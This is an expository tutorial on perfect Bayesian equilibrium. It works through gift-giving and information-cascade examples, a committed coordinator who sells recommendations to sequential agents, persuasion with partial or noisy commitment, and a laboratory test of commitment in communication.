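# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in sequential games with a committed coordinator and obedient agents

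## Background: hidden information, moves in sequence and a coordinator who goes first

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a prediction of how people will play a game in which they move one after another and some of them know things that others do not. It consists of a strategy for every player and a belief for every point at which a player might have to choose. Each player's strategy must be optimal given the beliefs and the other players' strategies, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

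Hiring is a standard example. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, describes Michael Spence's 1974 model of the job market, where a worker knows her own productivity and chooses a level of education. A firm sees her education but not her productivity, then offers a wage. The best wage to offer depends on what the firm believes about workers with that much education, and the worker's best choice depends in turn on what firms will pay at each level.

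Perfect Bayesian equilibrium also suits games in which a coordinator sets the terms before anyone else moves. He announces what he will charge and how he will turn people's reports into advice, and he cannot change either afterward. The others then decide whether to pay him and what to tell him. We first need some vocabulary, which a very small game can supply.

### A wrapped book

Slantchev (2008), in *Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, sets out a game that one can solve by hand. A giver comes into possession of a book, which is either a pocket reference on game theory or a Star Trek manual. He looks at it, wraps it, and decides whether to offer it to a recipient, who must accept or refuse before she unwraps it. She is struggling through a game theory course and would like the reference. Slantchev leaves the odds open; let the book be the game theory reference with probability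 1/4. If the giver keeps the book, both players get 0. If he offers it, the payoffs are these, with the giver's first:

| Book | She accepts | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory reference | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Star Trek manual | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

A *game tree* shows every way the game can go. This one starts with a chance move that picks the book, branches wherever somebody chooses, and ends in payoffs. A *history* is the path from the start of the tree to a given point. An *information set* is the set of all histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing. The giver has two information sets with one history in each, because he has seen the book. The recipient has one information set with two histories, one in which the giver offered the reference and one in which he offered the manual.

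A *strategy* is a complete plan, with a choice for each of the player's information sets. The giver has four plans (offer both books, offer only the reference, offer only the manual, offer neither) and the recipient has two. Players can also randomise. Because a strategy must be complete, the recipient needs a plan for receiving an offer even if the giver's plan is never to make one.

### Why Nash equilibrium lets in empty threats

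A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only her own. The gift game has one in which the giver always offers and the recipient accepts, and another in which he never offers and she would refuse if he did. In the second, he keeps the book because she would refuse an offer, which would leave him worse off by 1. She can't gain by changing her plan to refuse, because he never makes an offer.

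But she would do worse by carrying it out, since accepting beats refusing by exactly 1 whether the book is the reference (1 against 0) or the manual (0 against −1). Her refusal is an empty threat. An information set is *on path* if the equilibrium strategies reach it with positive probability, and *off path* otherwise. Empty threats can survive off path because Nash equilibrium evaluates plans only from the start of the game, and a bad choice at an information set that is never reached doesn't lower a player's expected payoff.

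Reinhard Selten raised the problem in 1965 with an example that Slantchev reproduces. The first player can stop the game, which gives both players 2, or pass the move to the second player. The second player then chooses between an outcome that gives the first player 3 and herself 1, and one that gives both players 0. If she threatens to choose the zeros, the first player stops, and that is a Nash equilibrium. Selten's remedy, *subgame perfection*, requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. *Equilibrium Refinements* (Wolitzky, 2024) defines a subgame as a single point in the tree and everything after it, provided that this does not split an information set. In Selten's example, the second player's move starts a subgame in which she prefers 1 to 0, so subgame perfection rules out her threat.

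Subgame perfection does not help in the gift game. The recipient's information set contains two histories, so a subgame cannot start at one of them, because it would exclude the other. Nor can it start earlier, at the giver's choice with a particular book in hand, because that would split the same set. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including the one with the empty threat. Manea makes the general point that when payoffs depend on an opening chance move that some players do not see, analysing a later stage as a separate game requires specifying what the players believe when they reach it.

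### Putting beliefs into the solution

A *belief system* gives, for each information set, a probability distribution over the histories in it. An *assessment* is a belief system together with the players' strategies. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is an assessment, not a set of strategies alone.

In the gift game, only the recipient's belief is in doubt. Let b be the probability she assigns to the reference when she receives an offer. Her expected payoff is b if she accepts and b − 1 if she refuses. Accepting is better for every b, so requiring her to hold a belief and act on it rules out the empty threat.

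The payoffs made that easy. Slantchev also has a second version in which refusing costs the recipient nothing, accepting the manual costs her 1, and the giver gets 2 instead of 1 when she accepts the reference. Now accepting gives her 2b − 1 and refusing gives 0, so she should accept only if b is at least 1/2. It therefore matters where b comes from. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies it whenever offers happen with positive probability. If the giver offers the reference with probability r and the manual with probability s, then

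b = (1/4)r / [(1/4)r + (3/4)s].

If he offers both books every time, she learns nothing from an offer and b stays at 1/4. She refuses, so he would do better not to offer. If he offers only the reference, b is 1 and she accepts, but then he would want to offer the manual too. In equilibrium, he always offers the reference and offers the manual one time in three, which makes b equal to (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2. She is then indifferent and accepts half the time. With the manual, he expects ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0 from offering, the same as from keeping it, so he is willing to randomise. With the reference, he expects ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½, so he offers. The strategies are optimal given the beliefs, which are themselves derived from the strategies, so one has to solve for both at once.

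### The three requirements

Wei and Anastasopoulos (2023), in *Sequential Bayesian Learning with A Self-Interested Coordinator*, list three conditions that an assessment must meet to be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium:

1. Sequential rationality: at every information set, the player's strategy maximises her expected payoff given her belief there.
2. Consistency on the equilibrium path: wherever the strategies lead with positive probability, beliefs follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule.
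3. Plausible beliefs off the path: the belief system also covers the information sets that the strategies never reach, and does so "in a reasonable way".

The third condition is the vague one. Take the second version of the gift game and suppose again that the giver never offers anything. Then r and s are both 0, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0. If the recipient would believe that a surprise offer was probably the manual, her best choice is to refuse it, and the giver's decision never to offer is sensible. This assessment meets the first two conditions. Whether it is an equilibrium depends on whether her belief counts as reasonable, and theorists have proposed several rival rules for deciding that.

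The history of perfect Bayesian equilibrium partly explains why its definition is loose. In 1975, Selten added the requirement that each strategy remain a best response when opponents make small mistakes. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, followed the spirit of Selten's criteria but made beliefs at every information set, on path or off, an explicit part of the solution. In their *sequential equilibrium*, off-path beliefs are the limits of Bayesian beliefs as the players' mistakes become vanishingly rare. According to Manea, the less demanding idea of perfect Bayesian equilibrium was already in use by then, and Fudenberg and Tirole (1991) described its various formulations in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*. Manea still found no single clear definition in the literature in 2010, and Wolitzky, teaching the same MIT course fourteen years later, reports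 several. All of them fall between sequential equilibrium and *weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which leaves off-path beliefs unrestricted.

### A paid adviser

Wei and Anastasopoulos compare their coordinator to a consultant. A client pays for a meeting, explains her situation and asks what to do. The consultant cannot ethically repeat what his many earlier clients told him, but he can use it to shape his advice.

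The *coordinator* moves first by committing to a *mechanism* f, a public rule that sets the fees and maps the agents' reports and the history of play to recommendations. A *recommendation* is the action that the coordinator privately suggests to the current agent. Commitment means that everyone knows f before making any decisions and that the coordinator cannot change it once the reports come in.

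*Obedience* is taking the recommended action. An agent may obey to avoid punishment or because the recommended action is her own best choice. Wei and Anastasopoulos assume a penalty large enough to ensure obedience. Such a penalty is feasible in their game because the coordinator knows what he recommended and sees what the agent did. Most real clients face no penalty for ignoring their accountant, and if they follow the advice, it is because they expect to do better that way.

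The client is paying for knowledge that came from earlier clients. Its value to her depends on how much of it she could have worked out without paying, by watching what those clients did next.

### Learning without a coordinator

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced a famous game to which Wei and Anastasopoulos later added a coordinator. We first consider the game without the coordinator.

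There is an unknown state of the world W, equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. It might be whether a new product is any good. Agents arrive one at a time. Each takes a single action, +1 or −1, and leaves for ever, with a payoff of 1 if her action matches the state and 0 if it does not. Before acting she receives a private signal, also +1 or −1, which is wrong with probability p, where p is less than 1/2. Given the state, the signals are independent of each other. She sees every earlier action and none of the earlier signals. (The 1992 paper uses p for the chance that a signal is *right*, so its formulas look different from those below.)

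Suppose for a moment that an agent did know some of the signals. Each +1 multiplies the odds in favour of W = +1 by (1 − p)/p, and each −1 divides them by the same amount, so opposite signals cancel. All that matters is the *signal count* n, the number of +1 signals minus the number of −1 signals:

P(W = +1 given n) = ((1 − p)/p)ⁿ / [((1 − p)/p)ⁿ + 1].

With p = 0.3 the probability is 0.50 at a count of 0, then 0.70 at 1, 0.84 at 2 and 0.93 at 3.

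### How two matching actions start a cascade

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the thirty years of work that followed, calls the first agents Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. In our example, p is still 0.3 and Ann's signal is +1.

Ann has no other information, so she assigns probability 0.70 to W = +1 and chooses +1. She would have chosen −1 if her signal had been −1, so everyone who sees her action knows her signal.

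Bob sees Ann choose +1. If his own signal is +1, the count is 2 and he chooses +1. If his signal is −1, the two cancel and he is indifferent. Wei and Anastasopoulos have him follow his own signal in that case, so his action reveals his signal, just as Ann's did.

Now suppose that Bob has also chosen +1. Carol infers that the count is 2 before she looks at her own signal, which will move it to 3 or 1. At 3 she should choose +1. At 1 she still puts probability 0.70 on W = +1, so she should choose +1 there as well. This situation, in which an agent's best action does not depend on her private information, is called an *information cascade*.

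Dan watches Carol choose +1 and learns nothing, because she would have done so with either signal. The *public belief*, the belief anyone could form from the publicly observed history, stays at 0.84. Dan therefore faces the same problem Carol faced and also chooses +1 whatever his signal, as does everyone after him. Nothing inside the game ends the cascade, even if every agent from Carol onwards holds a signal of −1.

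If Bob had chosen −1 after Ann's +1, the signals revealed by their actions would have cancelled out, and Carol would have been in the same position as Ann. A cascade therefore starts the first time one action has been chosen two more times than the other.

The tie-breaking rule affects the numbers more than one might expect. In the 1992 paper an indifferent Bob tosses a fair coin, so after two +1 actions Carol cannot be sure that his signal was +1. If W = +1, he follows Ann's +1 with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85; if W = −1, he does so with probability 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. The public belief is then 0.7 × 0.85 / (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.65), or about 0.75. A Carol with a signal of −1 brings that down to 0.57, which is still above one half, and she joins the cascade anyway. For p = 0.3 the two rules compare as follows:

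| | Bob follows his own signal | Bob tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Public belief in +1 after two +1 actions | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Chance of no cascade after two agents | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Chance of no cascade after ten agents | 0.013 | 0.0004 |
| Chance that the cascade is on the wrong action | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The last row comes from looking at agents in pairs. Under the own-signal rule, both agents in a pair choose correctly with probability (1 − p)² and both choose wrongly with probability p². Otherwise their choices cancel out, and the next pair starts from the same position. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability p²/[p² + (1 − p)²]. Under the coin-toss rule, the chance of a correct cascade is (1 − p)(2 − p)/[2(1 − p + p²)], by the formula in the 1992 paper.

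An agent who ignored everyone else would be right 70 per cent of the time. Watching a potentially endless line of predecessors raises that to 75 per cent with the coin and 84 per cent without it. If the signals themselves were public, late agents would almost always be right. Wei and Anastasopoulos drop the coin because it makes cascades start sooner and lowers welfare. This is to their credit, since it gives their coordinator a stronger baseline to beat.

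None of this requires anyone to be irrational or to enjoy conformity. The 1992 paper explicitly uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and its first two requirements are easy to check here. No agent's payoff depends on what later agents do, so she has no reason to act against her best guess to influence them, and all the beliefs described above come from Bayes' rule. The third requirement matters if Dan chooses −1 in the middle of a +1 cascade, an event with probability zero in the equilibrium. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assume that later agents still believe what they would have believed had he chosen +1.

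A cascade is also easy to break from outside because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues stress in the 2021 survey, it rests on very little evidence. If one public signal of −1 arrives during the +1 cascade above, the count everyone can infer falls from 2 to 1. An agent whose own signal is −1 is then back at even odds, and under the own-signal rule her action depends on her signal again. If nothing breaks the cascade, Carol, Dan and all their successors each hold a signal that nobody else will ever see. By the hundredth agent the public still has only the evidence of two signals, and a coordinator who had persuaded the others to report theirs truthfully would know far more.

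## The game that the coordinator's commitment creates

Agents will pay the coordinator and report truthfully only if they know what he will do with their reports. He therefore has to commit to how he will use the reports before the agents decide anything, and game theorists model this commitment as the first move of the game.

### A first move that everyone sees

In an ordinary game, a player sees only some of the actions that another player's strategy produces, and in equilibrium her beliefs about the rest of the strategy are correct. A coordinator who commits shows everyone his whole strategy in advance. Wei and Anastasopoulos therefore treat the mechanism f as an action that the agents observe, and place it first in the timeline.

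The agents remember what they have seen, so f is part of every later information set. An agent who faces a fee of 0.05 is at a different information set from one who faces a fee of 0.10, even if everything else is the same. An agent's strategy must specify a choice for both fees, and for every other mechanism that the coordinator could have announced, including those he never would.

Each f starts its own *continuation game*, which is whatever remains to be played after that announcement. One usually solves the whole game by working backwards, first finding how the agents would behave in each continuation game and then choosing the f that gives the coordinator the highest payoff.

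The coordinator's strategy is much simpler. He has only one information set, at the start, when he knows only the common prior, so choosing f is his entire plan. Reports reach him later, but f already fixes how he responds to them. Wei and Anastasopoulos note that f can therefore stand for his strategy, although strictly speaking it is an action. If he saw a clue about the state before announcing f, his strategy would have to specify a mechanism for each possible clue, and the agents might try to infer the clue from the announcement.

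### A recommendation game with two states

Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, gives an example small enough to solve completely. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is one agent, who chooses action 0 or action 1 and receives these payoffs:

| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 | −2 | 1 |

The coordinator wants the agent to take action 1 in both states. He gets 1 if she takes it and 0 if she doesn't. He charges no fee and collects no reports. His mechanism is a test of the state, whose result serves as a recommendation. He picks the test without knowing the state, a chance move determines the result, and the agent sees both the test he picked and the result.

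Let x be the probability that the test recommends action 1 in state 1, and y the probability that it does so in state 0. When the agent receives a recommendation of 1, Bayes' rule gives her a belief in state 1 of

b = ½x / (½x + ½y) = x/(x + y).

Action 1 then gives her an expected payoff of b − 2(1 − b) = 3b − 2, against 0 for action 0. She obeys if b is at least 2/3, which requires y ≤ x/2. The coordinator's payoff is the overall probability that he recommends 1, (x + y)/2. Raising x increases his payoff directly and also lets him raise y, so he sets x = 1 and y = 1/2.

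The best rule therefore always recommends action 1 in state 1 and recommends it half the time in state 0. After a recommendation of 1, the agent assigns state 1 probability 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3, just enough for her to obey. A recommendation of 0 occurs only in state 0, so she obeys that too. She takes action 1 with probability (1 + ½)/2 = 3/4.

A test with more possible results could not do better. The agent takes action 1 only when her belief in state 1 is at least 2/3, and her beliefs must average to the prior of 1/2. If she takes action 1 with probability q, then (2/3)q cannot exceed 1/2, so q cannot exceed 3/4.

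| Rule | Chance of action 1 | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Silence (the same recommendation in both states) | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best rule for the coordinator | 3/4 | 0 |

If the coordinator stays silent, the agent won't take action 1, because its average payoff at even odds is −1/2. Full disclosure is best for the agent, who then takes action 1 exactly when it benefits her. Under the coordinator's best rule, she gains as often as under full disclosure, but a quarter of the time his advice leads her to lose 2. These losses cancel her gains on average, so she is as well off as she would be with no advice.

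This calculation assumes that the agent starts from even odds whatever test the coordinator picks. Watson points out that most of the literature solves such games this way without explaining why the agent should start from even odds after a test she did not expect.

### The learning game with a coordinator

The sequential learning game has the same opening move but many agents, and here the coordinator has to collect his information from them. Wei and Anastasopoulos set out the order of events as follows:

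1. The coordinator announces f.
2. Chance draws the state W, which nobody sees.
3. An agent arrives. She sees who joined earlier and what everyone did, and decides whether to join. Everyone sees her decision.
4. She receives her private signal.
5. If she joined, she pays the fee and reports +1 or −1 to the coordinator, truthfully or not. He sends her a recommendation. Other agents see neither the report nor the recommendation.
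6. She takes her action in public and leaves, and the next agent arrives.

Each agent decides whether to join before she receives her signal, so her decision cannot reveal it. The fee depends only on the public record of joining and acting, so it is also the same whatever her signal. Any fee is subtracted from her payoff. The coordinator's payoff is the sum of the fees. If there are infinitely many agents, he discounts later fees, multiplying agent t's fee by δ^(t−1), where δ is between 0 and 1.

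An agent could face four kinds of decision. At each of them she knows f and the public record, plus the following:

| Decision | What else she knows |
|---|---|
| Whether to join | Nothing |
| What to report, if she joined | Her signal |
| How to act, if she stayed out | Her signal |
| How to act, if she joined | Her signal, her report and the recommendation |

The penalty for disobedience removes the last of these. An agent who has joined and received a recommendation still has an information set, but only one action is open to her there. Wei and Anastasopoulos therefore leave it out of the analysis and don't need to work out what she would infer from the recommendation. In the two-state game, by contrast, the agent's only decision is how to act on a recommendation, and nobody can make her obey it.

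The agents never learn the state or what earlier agents reported. If everyone before agent t joined, her belief must cover 2 possible states and 2^(t−1) possible sequences of reports, which makes 2^t combinations. Carol, the third agent, has eight combinations, and the tenth agent has 1,024.

### If the coordinator could change his mind

Suppose the coordinator in the two-state game could see the test result and change it before the agent saw it. He would change every 0 to 1. An agent who knew this would learn nothing from a recommendation of 1, so she would choose action 0. Being able to change the result would therefore reduce his payoff from 3/4 to 0.

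In the learning game, the coordinator has already taken the agent's money when he makes his recommendation, but he can still gain by misleading her. We can see how from a simple rule. Let signals be wrong with probability 0.3, as before. The coordinator recommends the action that the signal count favours, including the current agent's report, and if the count is zero he repeats his last recommendation.

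Ann reports +1 and the coordinator recommends +1. Bob's report takes the count to 2 or 0, and the coordinator recommends +1 to him either way. Carol gets a recommendation of −1 only if she and Bob have both reported −1. Her recommendation therefore matches the majority of the three signals, which is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. Without the advice she would be right with probability 0.70, since Bob takes the same action whatever his signal and she can learn nothing from it. The advice is therefore worth 0.084 to her. In Wei and Anastasopoulos's model, a profit-maximising coordinator sets each fee at the most the agent would pay for the advice.

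Once Carol has paid, the coordinator cares only about later fees, and he can sometimes raise them by giving her bad advice. This is because people pay more for advice when the public record leaves them unsure. Suppose that Bob and Carol both reported +1. The count is 3, the state is +1 with probability 0.93, and the rule requires him to recommend +1. If he recommends −1 instead, Carol has to take that action, and everyone watching wrongly infers that she and Bob both reported −1. The public belief in +1 is then 0.30 instead of 0.81. Dan would pay nothing in either case, because one more report cannot change the recommendation. But the fifth agent would pay up to 0.084 instead of 0.045.

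If Carol knew he could do this, she would not pay 0.084. She might refuse to join even if joining were free, since it obliges her to take whatever action he recommends.

The coordinator might also raise the price after Carol reports her signal. If her signal is +1, she will choose +1 whatever Bob reported, so the advice is worth nothing to her. If her signal is −1, it cancels Ann's, and the advice raises her chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.7. So if she reports −1, the coordinator learns that he could demand a second fee of up to 0.2 before advising her.

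Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, analyse this problem for a designer who deals with the same agent over several periods and can commit to the current period's mechanism but not to later ones. With full commitment, economists can restrict attention to mechanisms in which agents report truthfully, a result known as the *revelation principle*. With limited commitment, the agent may misreport because the designer will use what he learns against her in the next period. Doval and Skreta deal with this by making the amount that the designer learns part of the mechanism, and by requiring each later mechanism to be the best one for him given what he knows by then. They recall Coase's conjecture that, under some conditions, a monopolist selling a durable good loses essentially all its profit if it cannot commit to future prices.

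In the learning game, each agent takes one action and then leaves permanently, so the coordinator has no later period in which to exploit her report. His commitment has to protect her only during that visit, from when she pays until she acts.

### Ties and rival continuations

The best rule in the two-state game leaves the agent exactly indifferent when she receives a recommendation of 1. Suppose she would refuse when indifferent. The coordinator could set y to 0.49 instead of 0.5, which would give her a strict reason to obey and give him 0.745. Setting y to 0.499 would give him 0.7495, and he could always get closer to 3/4 without reaching it. He would have no best choice, so an equilibrium exists only if she obeys when indifferent.

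The learning game also has ties. A coordinator who charges Carol exactly 0.084 leaves her indifferent about joining, but he can fix that by charging slightly less. Bob gets a recommendation of +1 whatever he reports, so he is indifferent between reporting truthfully and lying. If he always reports +1, the coordinator can tell Carol only what she could work out herself, and he loses her fee of 0.084. Lowering Bob's fee would not break this tie, because he pays the same fee whichever report he makes. Wei and Anastasopoulos assume that agents break all such ties in the coordinator's favour.

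The same mechanism can thus lead to one continuation in which Bob is truthful and Carol pays, or to another in which Bob isn't truthful and Carol stays out. Every agent makes a best choice in both. The value of f to the coordinator depends on which continuation the agents expect.

*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) makes this dependence explicit. An adviser learns the state and then talks to a decision-maker. He cannot commit to what he will say, but before learning the state he can commit to payments that depend on the state and on her action, as a shopkeeper does by offering a refund on defective goods. The promise is enforceable because somebody verifies the state afterwards. An equilibrium must specify how play continues after every promise he could make. The adviser's best commitment payoff is the most he can get if the continuation most favourable to him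 follows his promise, and his worst commitment payoff is the most he can secure if the least favourable one does.

The two-state game shows the difference once the coordinator can see the state and choose what to say. Suppose he promises to burn 2 units of money if the agent takes action 1 in state 0, but a coin toss that only he sees decides whether the promise is in force. When it is in force, he prefers action 0 in state 0 and recommends it. Otherwise he recommends action 1. The recommendations then have exactly the probabilities of the best disclosure rule, and if the agent follows them, the coordinator gets 3/4 without ever burning money. Geffner proves that lotteries of this kind always give the coordinator as much as he could get by committing directly to a disclosure rule.

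But the agent could also ignore his messages and take action 0. He would then have no reason to make them informative, so ignoring them would be sensible. This is therefore also a continuation equilibrium, and it gives him 0. To guard against it, he has to pay her. In Geffner's formula, the secure payoff is the highest total payoff from any one fixed action minus what the agent could get without advice. Always taking action 1 gives a total of 1 − ½ = ½, and she can get 0 on her own, so he can secure ½. He does this by paying her ½ whenever she takes action 1 and promising to burn money if she takes action 0. With both promises in force, he wants action 1 in either state, so his messages carry no information that could lead her to take another action. The best commitment payoff is therefore ¾ and the worst is ½.

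When both players can make promises, they can end up worse off than if neither could, depending on which continuation follows the promises. In another of Geffner's examples, the two players' payoffs add up to 6 in every equilibrium without commitments. When they commit simultaneously, there is also an equilibrium with a total of 5. When the decision-maker commits first, totals as low as 2 are possible, although 6 is still possible. A player cannot escape these worse outcomes by making a different promise, because in these equilibria uninformative talk follows any such change.

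### When agents see the commitment imperfectly

So far the agents have seen f perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if they don't, and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through an example. A leader chooses S or C, and a follower then does the same. The leader's payoff comes first:

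| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower chose simultaneously, the leader would play C, which gives the leader 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower would also play C, and the leader would get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, she matches it, so the leader plays S and gets 5.

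Now suppose the follower sees the leader's move correctly with probability 0.99 and sees the other move with probability 0.01. If the leader is certain to play S in equilibrium, a follower who sees C must conclude that she has misread the move, so she plays S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and get 6. Therefore the leader cannot be certain to play S in equilibrium, and the only equilibrium without randomising has both playing C.

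Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. In this example the leader can play S with probability 0.99. A follower who sees C then thinks it equally likely that the leader played C or that she misread S, so she is indifferent between S and C. If she plays S 49 per cent of the time when she sees C, the leader is willing to randomise as well. The leader gets 4.99, almost the full value of commitment. Van Damme and Hurkens show that when the noise is small, the game Bagwell analysed always has such an equilibrium. In Turocy's example it survives until accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

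Other evidence also favours the reply. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that, for any number of players and all but specially chosen payoffs, small noise leaves at least one noise-free outcome approximately intact. A laboratory experiment, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's with signals of different quality and found no support for his result among experienced players.

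A cost of observing the leader's action may undermine commitment more than noise does. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe that action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if she could not observe it. A follower who is sure what the leader will do doesn't pay to check, and a leader who isn't observed has no reason to keep to the plan. The same paper finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational.

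### When the commitment binds only sometimes, or not at all

A coordinator's commitment may also bind only some of the time. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, study a rule that binds with probability ρ. Otherwise the coordinator sees the state and recommends whatever he likes. The agent cannot tell whether the rule was binding. When it isn't, the coordinator never recommends an action he doesn't want the agent to take, so in any state the total probability of such recommendations is at most ρ.

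In the two-state game, the best rule recommends action 0 half the time in state 0, which requires ρ to be at least 1/2. If ρ is 0.4, then even if the recommendation matches the state whenever the rule binds, the agent still receives a recommendation of action 1 in state 0 with probability 0.6. Her belief after that recommendation is 1/1.6 = 0.625, which is below 2/3, so she ignores it and the coordinator gets nothing. He gets the full 3/4 for any ρ of at least 1/2 and nothing for any smaller ρ.

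The agent in Zhang and Li's model also does not know which of several possible rules is in place. Before she acts, a trusted certifier publishes a sample of recommendations together with the true states, and she updates her beliefs about the rule. The coordinator's channel opens only if, given her updated beliefs, obeying is her best choice after every recommendation she might receive. Zhang and Li prove that after any sample that meets this condition, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which she obeys.

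Zhang and Li also show that a large enough sample will probably pass, provided that the possible rules all use the same recommendations and the true rule gives her a strict reason to obey. The coordinator's best rule in the two-state game gives her no strict reason, so he could rely on this guarantee only by being slightly more truthful than he would like. They assume the rule is already installed and do not show that a coordinator would choose to install it.

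Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, remove the commitment. Their adviser runs tests in private, and the agent does not know how many he was able to run. He then chooses which results to show her, but he cannot forge any. Arieli and Stewart prove that, under general conditions, there is an equilibrium in which he does as well as with full commitment, even though the agent knows that he is picking the most flattering result.

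Their construction carries over easily to the two-state game. Suppose that after each test the adviser has a probability of 1/2 of being unable to run another, so he runs two on average. Each test is always positive in state 1 and is positive with probability 1/3 in state 0. He shows the agent one result, a positive one if he has any. In state 0 he gets at least one positive result half the time, so her belief after seeing a positive is 2/3 and she takes action 1 with probability 3/4, as under the best committed rule. If he could run only one test, a positive result would raise her belief to 3/4. He has to use stricter tests than he would if he couldn't select the results, because she knows that he does.

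The theorem requires that the adviser can always run at least one test, and that the agent has some response to unexpected evidence that the adviser likes no better, in any state, than the actions he could have obtained by following the plan. If the adviser wants the same action in every state, she always has such a response. He still cannot fake a result. If he could invent positive results in the two-state game, his payoff would fall back to 0.

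### Commitment in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested whether people use commitment in these ways. The design and figures below come from their 2019 working paper.

An urn holds two blue balls and one red one, and the computer draws a ball. A receiver guesses its colour and earns $2 if she is right. A sender earns $2 if she guesses red, whatever the colour. She should therefore guess red only if she believes it at least as likely as blue, and without information she should guess blue. The game has three stages:

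1. The sender chooses how often to send each message for each colour. The receiver sees this plan.
2. The sender learns the colour and can secretly revise the plan.
3. The receiver gets a message and guesses. The message comes from the original plan with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise.

Fréchette and colleagues set ρ at 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and skipped the second stage when ρ was 1. The sender could send a false message in half of the treatments, but could only name the true colour or send a neutral message in the other half. They recruited 384 New York University undergraduates for 24 sessions, four for each of the six treatments. Each subject kept one role for 25 paid rounds with randomly changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

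With ρ = 1 and lying allowed, this is the two-state game with different numbers. The sender should always say "red" when the ball is red and do so half the time when it is blue. If he cannot lie, he can get the same result by staying silent (sending the neutral message) for every red ball and half of the blue ones. Commitment should therefore increase the information he conveys when he can lie and reduce it when he can't. Without commitment, a sender who can lie conveys nothing, while one who can't would reveal every red ball, and the receiver would take silence to mean blue. Commitment lets the sender who can't lie promise to stay silent about red balls too.

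The researchers measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and a perfect Bayesian's guess. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal everything.

| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying possible: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lying possible: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Lying impossible: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Lying impossible: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

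Both rows of observations move in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. The strongest evidence that people understood commitment comes from senders who made both an original and a revised plan. With ρ = 0.8 and lying possible, the correlation was 0.43 for the original plans and 0.02 for the revised ones. The same senders planned to be fairly informative, then tried to reveal almost nothing once they knew the colour. When they could not lie, the correlation rose from 0.83 for the original plans to 0.99 for the revised ones. Receivers mostly ignored the original plan when it was unlikely to bind and responded to it when it was certain to bind.

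When lying was possible, the shortfall was probably smaller than the gap between 0.34 and 0.50 suggests, because the measure counts only information that would change a Bayesian's guess. A sender who says "red" for 55 per cent of blue balls instead of 50 leaves a Bayesian receiver's belief in red just below one half, so she always guesses blue and he scores 0. Fréchette and colleagues also calculated the average belief in red that a Bayesian would hold. With full commitment, this average was 0.53 when the ball was red and 0.23 when it was blue, close to the predicted 0.50 and 0.25.

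The results without lying are much harder to reconcile with the theory. Full commitment should have brought the correlation down to 0.50, but it stayed at 0.77. The researchers attribute much of this discrepancy to *commitment blindness*, their term for some senders planning as if they had no commitment. Such a sender reveals red balls even when he could earn more by hiding them, and says "red" every time even when he could earn more by being somewhat honest. When the researchers estimated a model that included such senders, it reproduced a considerable part of the gap between the two rules.

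## First requirement: every choice is best given the chooser's beliefs

The first requirement, *sequential rationality*, is that a player's strategy must be at least as good for her as any alternative, given her beliefs. This must hold at each of her information sets, including those that are never reached when everyone follows their strategies.

### Expected payoff at an information set

Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, write the calculation out in full. Suppose that player i is at information set I. Let μ(h | I) be the probability that she assigns to history h, and u(z) her payoff if the game ends at z. Let r(z | h, σ) be the probability of getting from h to z if everyone follows the strategies σ from h onwards. Her expected payoff is then

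U(σ, μ | I) = Σₕ μ(h | I) Σ_z r(z | h, σ) u(z).

The assessment is sequentially rational if, for every player i, every information set I of hers and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

U(σ, μ | I) ≥ U(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, μ | I),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies.

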